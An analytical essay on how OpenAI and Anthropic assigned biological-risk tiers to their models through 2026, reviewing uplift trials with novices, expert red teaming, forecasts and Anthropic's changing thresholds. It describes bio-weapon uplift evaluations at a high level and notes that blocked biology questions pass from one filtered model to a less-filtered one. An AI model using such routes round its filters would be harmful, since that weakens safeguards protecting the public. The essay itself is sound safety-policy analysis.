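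If o3 and GPT-5 were about equally capable in biology, either o3 deserved a High rating in April or GPT-5 didn't strictly need one in August. OpenAI's account is consistent with either possibility, because the company considered both models borderline. Between the two releases, OpenAI changed how it treated borderline models. Its risk tiers, if plotted over time as a measure of AI progress, would therefore show a jump in the summer of 2025 that hardly appears in the biology scores.

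The tests showed that GPT-5, like o3 before it, knew more than most specialists about the questions asked. The tests did not rule out that this knowledge could enable a novice to build a biological weapon.

GPT-5 lost ten points on the Hendrycks scale because it lacked long-term memory, but it had other weaknesses too. It scored 0.15 on a task that involved programming a laboratory robot, compared with 0.22 for people. It also couldn't complete any of five simulated network break-ins without hints, while a smaller version of GPT-5 completed one.

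### From exception to default

High-tier safeguards were still unusual in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) noted that the company had applied its special classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family. Over the following year, OpenAI extended the high rating from its most capable systems to the ones people use for everyday questions.

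OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) confirms that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast "Instant" models that OpenAI placed in the High tier for biology. OpenAI set it to do relatively little reasoning before it answers. By the standards of 2025, its test results would have made it a marginal case. It beat the virology experts but fell short of the expert marks on questions about published protocols and failed experiments. On tacit knowledge, it passed the 80% mark only when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers.

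OpenAI announced this rating in one sentence, without the earlier discussion of cusps and definitive evidence. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to all three models in a new family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new versions of Luna and of Sol, the family's flagship, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that month, including for free users. OpenAI continued to treat both models as High, by then with a more standard justification, because each passed its indicative thresholds on three of the four laboratory-skill tests. Neither passed any of the tests for Critical.

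A model's "High" tier can also reflect abilities that most of its users never see. OpenAI tested the August models for dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit of what they could do. This is sensible, since an attacker would choose the highest setting available. For ordinary safety tests, such as how the models respond to users in distress, OpenAI used the lowest effort, because that represents most use.

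OpenAI's High rating for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a life-science research model trained from GPT-5.5, sounds less like a precaution. OpenAI reported that the model's biological evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. The model is better than GPT-5.5 at useful biology and comparable to it elsewhere, which makes it a mild real-world example of a developer strengthening one ability and leaving the others where they were. Even here, the evidence came from evaluations of the model rather than from watching a novice succeed with its help.

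### Are the labels publicity?

A sceptic could see all this as marketing. A company that says its product is almost too dangerous to release is also saying that the product is powerful, and it gets credit for responsibility. The companies chose the tests, set the thresholds and interpreted the results. Anthropic had decided on extra protections before it finished testing, and OpenAI gave GPT-5 a High rating mainly as preparation.

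A more careful version of the criticism concerns the tests rather than motives. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examines whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision on Opus 4. It points out that most public multiple-choice tests in this area quickly stopped being informative, because AI systems went from below expert level in early 2023 to nearly perfect scores. Once every new model passes these tests, a developer that relies on them can be expected to conclude that it cannot rule out the risk.

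Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, responded to the doubts when the company released ChatGPT agent. He said the view that models only repeat what a search engine would find "may have been true in 2024 but is definitely not true today" (Nolan, 2025, in *Fortune*). He also argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and skills. He acknowledged that OpenAI couldn't be sure the agent would enable a novice, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

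Some evidence supports the change that Barak described. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own planning trial, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the group with Opus 4 scored far higher than the internet group. The two experiments used different participants and graders, so they don't measure the change precisely, but the evidence that models became more helpful is hard to dismiss.

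In its broader defence, Anthropic argues that an attack is unlikely but could have unusually severe consequences, and that cheaper equipment and materials have already removed some of the old barriers. It admits that planning trials are imperfect stand-ins for real attempts, and that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk. In a small laboratory pilot in 2024, it saw no sign that Claude helped, and it was co-sponsoring a larger study.

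Publicity is a poor explanation for much of what the companies did. They published scores that fell short of their own thresholds, and Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 when the results would have allowed a more dramatic conclusion. They also accepted the burden of the safeguards. Giving a free chatbot a High rating in one line of a technical document was also unlikely to attract much attention.

Habit may explain the later ratings better. Once a company has built the safeguards, extending them to another model is probably cheaper than running a study large enough to show that the model doesn't need them. If so, the number of models rated High will keep growing even if no one learns more about how much they can help a novice.

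## Do models in these tiers help novices do real laboratory work?

In the largest public trial so far, novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 were no more likely to finish a demanding set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But on written tests, models of the same generation beat most experts and made novices several times as accurate. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first decisions about risk tiers in 2025, before the laboratory trial was finished.

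### How models and novices do on paper

The virology troubleshooting questions used in several of those decisions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped develop the questions. Experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

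The test involves no novices. A specialist wrote each question and included the relevant details of the failed experiment, which a novice might have left out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a study closer to real use, in which non-experts wrote laboratory plans for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that their odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI graded the plans on a ten-point scale and checked the scale by trying out selected AI-written plans in a laboratory.

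The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two groups' success rates. If 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, their odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives a success rate of about 54% for the group with AI, which would make them 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* nevertheless reported the result as "almost five times more likely".

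*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of how large language models (LLMs) affect novices' performance, conducted entirely on computers. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one long coding task each, with or without AI. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

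Experts without AI had answered four of the eight sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain some of the novices' lead.

A ratio also looks impressive when few people succeed without help. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Participants also knew whether they were in the AI condition, and a few found some of the test questions online, but neither problem seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference.

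Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could. Refusals probably weren't the main reason, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused.

These gains on written tasks are fairly recent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, compared with using the internet.

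### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial from late June to late August 2025 and recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences.

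Participants had an equipped laboratory and 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety and told them what to achieve, but not how. Participants had to find their own instructions and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August 7. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. People could switch freely between models, so the trial can't isolate the effect of Opus 4 or GPT-5.

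The tasks represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and they use a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The three core tasks are growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered the completion of all three as their main outcome, since failure at any one would stop a person from building a virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

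| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group, which had no AI, completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

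AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks and used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and so reach significance more easily. A single result near the cut-off is therefore suggestive at best.

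After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For completing the core tasks together, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). These estimates use more of the data than the main result does, but they are somewhat less trustworthy because the researchers chose this analysis afterwards.

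The researchers also divided every task except the warm-up into smaller steps, 22 in all. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the last step of assembling DNA. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

A score of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead can last through the whole task even if AI doesn't help again. That lead could still matter to someone who has more than eight weeks.

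### Smaller and less public studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that used an older model and an easier task. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five who used the internet without AI. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the internet group's final total as three, although the successes it describes add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck,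 so the final totals reflect that help as well as any difference between AI and the internet.

The pilot's observations are more useful than its numbers. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The version in the final study largely avoided this problem, but some people found its answers so long that reading them slowed the work.

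AISI has hinted at stronger results. Its internal studies found that novices with an LLM "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (physical work with liquids and living material), according to Transformer. This alone doesn't establish uplift, because some novices in Active Site's trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI. Measuring uplift requires a comparison with novices who have only the internet. AISI says it aims to publish more from its laboratory research.

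### What the trial rules out

Under the demonstrated-ability standard, the Active Site trial does not show that the models helped novices complete the core tasks, because the interval of 0.24 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Under the "cannot rule out" standard, the answer depends on how much help would be dangerous. The trial is hard to reconcile with any effect above 2.62 times, so a developer worried only about a fivefold improvement, the example Vaccaro and colleagues use, could call these models safe on this measure, but one worried about a doubling could not.

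The trial's combined estimate also supports keeping the safeguards on, if one accepts the costs in the invented example given earlier. A rough calculation from the estimate's range puts the chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task at about 13%. In the example, safeguards were worth having whenever the chance of danger was above 0.8%.

The absolute numbers are more reassuring. If AI multiplied the internet group's 6.6% success rate by 2.62, only about 17% of novices would complete the core tasks. That is less reassuring if a hundred would-be attackers try instead of one, because some of them would probably succeed.

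A real attacker would also face problems that the trial left out. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked participants to link the steps into one project. These choices made success easier than it would be outside the trial, and the trial did not measure whether AI helps with the missing parts. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

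The trial therefore doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong to activate high tiers in 2025. Both had said only that they couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices, and the trial rules out only a very large effect. But it makes a stronger reading of the activations, that the models could already turn a beginner into a competent virologist, much less plausible.

### Why high test scores don't carry over to the bench

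One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Copying someone's hand movements is easier than following a written description, and text is a poor way to learn what healthy cells look like.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people overstate how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. It separates routine manual skills, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years to develop. Large numbers of students learn the routine skills every year. The paper argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only these skills, so inexperience offers weak protection.

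The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because it depends on clean technique and a trained eye, but 55% of the internet group managed it. However, only 12% of that group produced the virus. Unlike Active Site's participants, many of the students Jia and colleagues have in mind also had someone to correct their mistakes.

Wrong advice from the models is another part of the explanation, possibly a large one. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the trial's AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on DNA assembly, the one task where the AI group did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them, which is desk work that a capable model should have been able to do.

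The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly, including many who ordered the right pieces along with others and then used the wrong ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

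Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a mistake that doomed the attempt before the physical work began. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of them would probably have failed anyway, and the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful in general. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that poor manual skill explains the result. It also makes the result less reassuring, because developers can fix a model's mistakes more easily than they can improve a novice's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

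*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether models can plan this kind of DNA work from start to finish, suggests that the problem remains. It finds that frontier models can handle many of the separate operations but don't yet reliably combine them into a complete plan. The two findings are compatible, since choosing a few pieces from a list is much easier than planning a whole experiment.

A failed plan in that test usually looks finished and well argued. Only someone who already knows what the experiment needs can see the error, which is a particular problem for novices. Asking a model several times makes it more likely that one of the answers is right, but the user still has to recognise which one.

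Novices also ask poor questions. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. Some people hardly used the models. But heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells, so asking more often wouldn't have been enough. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models handle badly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did, which would reduce this problem even if users don't improve.

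Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Was the trial too small?

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups did, so the trial, which they call underpowered, had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

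By a rough calculation, a repeat study would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate. Giving people more time, so that more of them finish, would also improve that chance.

The low success rates are still informative, as the forecasts for the trial show. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main result before anyone knew it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

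| Median forecast for the core tasks | Internet only | With AI | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The trial strongly contradicts the forecast of 27% for the AI group, because with four successes among 77 people the true rate is very unlikely to be above about 13%. The forecast that AI would roughly double success was probably wrong too, but the trial doesn't firmly contradict it, since a 2.3-fold increase lies inside the interval.

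Virologists made the worst forecasts overall, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. But dividing their median forecast for novices with AI by their median for novices without it gives the smallest effect of any group of forecasters. That ratio is close to the 1.32 that the researchers estimated with their statistical model, though with 17 virologists the match may be luck.

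The result changed forecasters' views of risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or costs a trillion dollars. After 65 of the forecasters learned the result, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, forecasters gave a median of 0.7%. They evidently think laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

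### Is the result out of date?

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's researchers, wrote in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, better models than the participants' were already available, and current models are better still. The trial set an upper limit on how much the models of mid-2025 could help novices, but that limit does not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

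We can only guess how much better a newer model would do. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials could find greater uplift. The forecasters were less optimistic, and once they knew the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Their forecasts for the first trial were too high, so these may be too, but AI has also beaten most forecasters' expectations on written tests.

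Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The AI developer Reflection described a small novice trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), but participants spent five hours writing plans, not doing laboratory work. The trial found that Reflection's Beam model helped less than a rival, Kimi K3. This comparison can suggest whether releasing Beam adds to the existing danger, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

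Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than Righetti's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product launches, and using them to check whether written tests can be trusted. This would work for models that a company can restrict later, but the results would come too late for models whose weights anyone can download.

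### Are novices the right people to test?

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also responds to the trial, arguing that researchers should worry more about what AI does for people who already have training. A trained biologist can reject a bad answer, ask a precise follow-up question and carry out the advice. If wrong answers and poor questions explain why novices got so little from AI, experts should get more from it.

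That may well be true of the danger as a whole, and developers have begun to run written trials with experts. METR agrees in its post that such studies are essential but expects them to be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Novices were still the right choice for judging the 2025 tiers, because CBRN-3 and OpenAI's High threshold both concern people with basic technical backgrounds.

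The trial's participants still don't fully match the people the thresholds describe. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science or engineering degree, which would include a biology graduate who has spent several terms in teaching laboratories. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in its main techniques. Some people covered by the thresholds are therefore more skilled than anyone in the trial, and an AI model's advice may make the most difference to them.

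## What happens when a model nears the next tier and the evidence stays unclear?

In 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model required it. In 2026, the company was similarly unsure about its next threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. This time it concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold, but it still added safeguards to the strongest ones.

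### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about its models' risk when it announced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that a given model posed little risk. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Settling the question takes slower studies of people using a model. Anthropic had supported one such study, a trial with novices, but it left the question open, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

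Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, gives three reasons why it is hard to judge from test scores how dangerous a model is. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and testers have to use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Nine months after first activating ASL-3, the company still had "high uncertainty" about whether its models met even the lower threshold, CB-1.

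Anthropic had also stopped collecting some of the evidence that might have helped. Since Opus 4, it has applied ASL-3 safeguards by default to any model with similar or greater general capabilities, in effect treating general ability as enough to place a model in the tier. It saves its expensive planning trials for weaker models, whose status is less obvious, so the trial result it listed for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 came from Opus 4.

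Acting as a precaution also left Anthropic with a weak case for action across the industry, the company says. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would bring consensus, because it could show governments and rival companies evidence of a new danger and ask them to act. Instead, it could show them only that it hadn't been able to rule the danger out.

### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's earlier policies described ASL-3 in detail but left the later sets of safeguards mostly undefined. Version 3 keeps the thresholds but no longer prescribes lists of safeguards for future models, which Anthropic had come to consider "overly rigid".

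Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that, at CB-2, developers make a "strong argument" that neither access to their products nor theft of their weights would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it if other developers don't.

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some internal ones, describes the threats and safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap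 of nonbinding safety goals.

The reports state their conclusions in words. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones low, with substantial uncertainty. Readers can follow the reasoning, but they can't check a rating like "low" against a threshold, as they could check whether an uplift of 2.53 was below 2.8.

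Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act, while a report in which the company admits the risk is too high but defends the release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress.

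On reflection, they came to a more positive view. A footnote in the old commitment had always let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They think it's better to be open about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models, and note that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguards.

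Another argument for the change, which Williams and Freund attribute to Anthropic, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. If version 3 removed that incentive, Anthropic's later judgements should be more honest. CB-2 was the first serious test of this in biology.

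### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

In February, the novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, although its automated tests no longer supported that conclusion much. The model scored 60% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, compared with 14% for people with PhDs. It also passed the lower mark on all six computational biology tasks and the upper mark on three. A year earlier, Opus 4 was clearly below the lower mark on four of them.

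The reassuring evidence came from tests with human experts. In one trial, PhD-level experts used Opus 4.6 to write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger. Experts who probed the model for dangerous help, a practice called red teaming, found it useful for speeding up research but not consistently capable of original ideas.

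Anthropic again combined expert red teaming with trials when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April. The trials included one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. Anthropic later said its judgements about CB-2 had been much clearer for models before Mythos 5 than for Mythos 5 itself.

### Mythos 5: close to the line

On June 9, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra filters on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with relevant filters lifted, and only vetted partners can use it.

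Anthropic concluded in its system card for the two models that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model near the threshold. Much of the evidence came from three exercises with people.

| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps |
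| New chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model and three with only the internet | Moderate uplift overall, and plans that looked plausible on paper but faced unsolved practical problems |
| Protecting rice from an engineered fungus | Six PhD biologists, each paired with a language-model expert | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |

The harmless rice exercise gave the strongest sign of CB-2 abilities. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of those were world-leading experts on the fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic took the ranking to suggest that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

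That may be true, but six teams are too few to establish it. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, so the ranking is consistent with specialist knowledge no longer mattering, but also with specialists keeping a small advantage that didn't happen to show. Anthropic doesn't report any teams that worked without the model, so we can't tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

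Automated tests added to the concern. In one, Mythos 5 learned from a small set of measurements how RNA sequences affected an unknown property, then predicted that property for new sequences. It scored above the 90th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. In another, it predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble correctly. Earlier models did worse when Anthropic supplied misleading training data, but Mythos 5 didn't. Anthropic interpreted this as better scientific judgement.

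Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and materially improve the team's chances, but couldn't replace most kinds of world-class expertise, though it might already be able to in a few areas. The deciding weaknesses were that the model rarely produced ideas reviewers considered new and that its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and carried out the plan anyway.

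The wording of the threshold mattered here, and Anthropic had rewritten it on May 26, two weeks before the release. The new version requires a model to substitute for scarce experts, while the February version required only significant help. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 says that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very much like the significant help described in February.

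Mythos 5 might still not have crossed the earlier threshold, which also required much greater harm than the new one. "Significant help" was arguably a poor test, since almost any good research tool significantly helps an expert. But changing the definition so soon before a borderline case makes the verdict harder to trust, even if the new definition is better.

### Opus 5: a verdict without human trials

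In July, Anthropic made its next CB-2 decision, on Claude Opus 5, a general-access model it considered less capable overall than Fable 5. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic ran only automated tests because it didn't expect the model to surpass Mythos 5. Opus 5 roughly matched Mythos 5 on those tests and sometimes beat it. For example, it scored 59% on the virology troubleshooting questions, compared with 56% for Mythos 5.

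Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model, partly because of a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Each protein had to bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 made two attempts and kept getting stuck checking its own work. In one attempt it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 designs, and in the other it produced none and went silent for the last eight hours.

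Mythos 5 made one attempt and an early version of Opus 5 made two, so luck could explain some of the difference. Better instructions or software might also fix the failure. The comparison matters because Opus 5 has only the standard ASL-3 filters, and since its release Fable 5 has passed blocked biology questions to it. If Opus 5 is as capable as Mythos 5 in biology, Fable 5's wider filters achieve very little.

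### Mythos 5.1: few experts, mixed ratings

In September, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 as well, and said so more plainly than it had for Mythos 5. Experts rated the model's help with dangerous scenarios from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

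Anthropic also repeated the rice exercise, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell specialist submissions from generalist ones, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

| Model | New evidence from people | CB-2 verdict | Biology filters for general users |
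|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Two trials with PhD-level experts, and red teaming | Not met, under the earlier wording | Standard ASL-3 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Three exercises, and red teaming | Not crossed, but near the border | Almost all biology blocked at launch |
| Opus 5 (July) | None | Not crossed | Standard ASL-3 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Rice exercise, and red teaming | Not crossed | Wider than ASL-3 |

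On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about Mythos 5.1. The model's plans contained order-of-magnitude scaling errors and doses that were guesses. It tended to suggest the same design however people prompted it. To catch such mistakes, a team would still need the specialist the model was supposed to replace.

The process behind the verdict was less convincing. Three chemists gave ratings of 3, 3 and 0, so a fourth could have changed the overall result considerably. Most of the red teaming used an earlier version of the model without refusals, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Because those weaknesses kept the model below CB-2, any resulting error would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

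The automated tests may understate the model's ability too. In the basic RNA test, it had two hours of computing and a limited amount of text to work with. It did better on every measure when Anthropic gave it a longer allowance and graded reports from earlier attempts. Because the reports were also a form of help, the improvement doesn't show what extra time alone would do, but the model can clearly score higher than it did in the basic test.

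Outside experts took part in the exercises and graded some of the results, but the card reports no independent assessment of the verdict. Version 3.4 wouldn't have required one, because it makes outside review compulsory only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. A model could cross CB-2 without meeting either condition. Since the biological verdicts now depend on the judgement of a few people, it seems wrong to leave outside review of them optional.

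### Does "cannot rule out" still govern?

For CB-1, it does. Anthropic says it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default "without compelling evidence to the contrary".

Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, a model had to be sufficiently far below a threshold to avoid the next set of safeguards. Anthropic no longer applies that standard when deciding whether a model has reached CB-2. A model "near the border" would have struggled to meet it, and Anthropic would probably have had to treat Mythos 5 as past the threshold or limit further training. Version 3.4 has no equivalent rule for undetermined cases.

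The change is clearest in how Anthropic treats missing evidence. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. The Mythos 5 card lists this gap with the weaknesses that count against placing the model in CB-2, whereas under the 2025 rule it would have been a reason for caution.

Anthropic's safeguards still reflect the old caution. The company plans to apply wider filters to models that reach CB-2, and it applied wider filters to Fable 5 without concluding that the model had reached that tier. The label therefore made less difference to the public than it might seem. This also suggests that Anthropic didn't withhold the label to avoid filtering.

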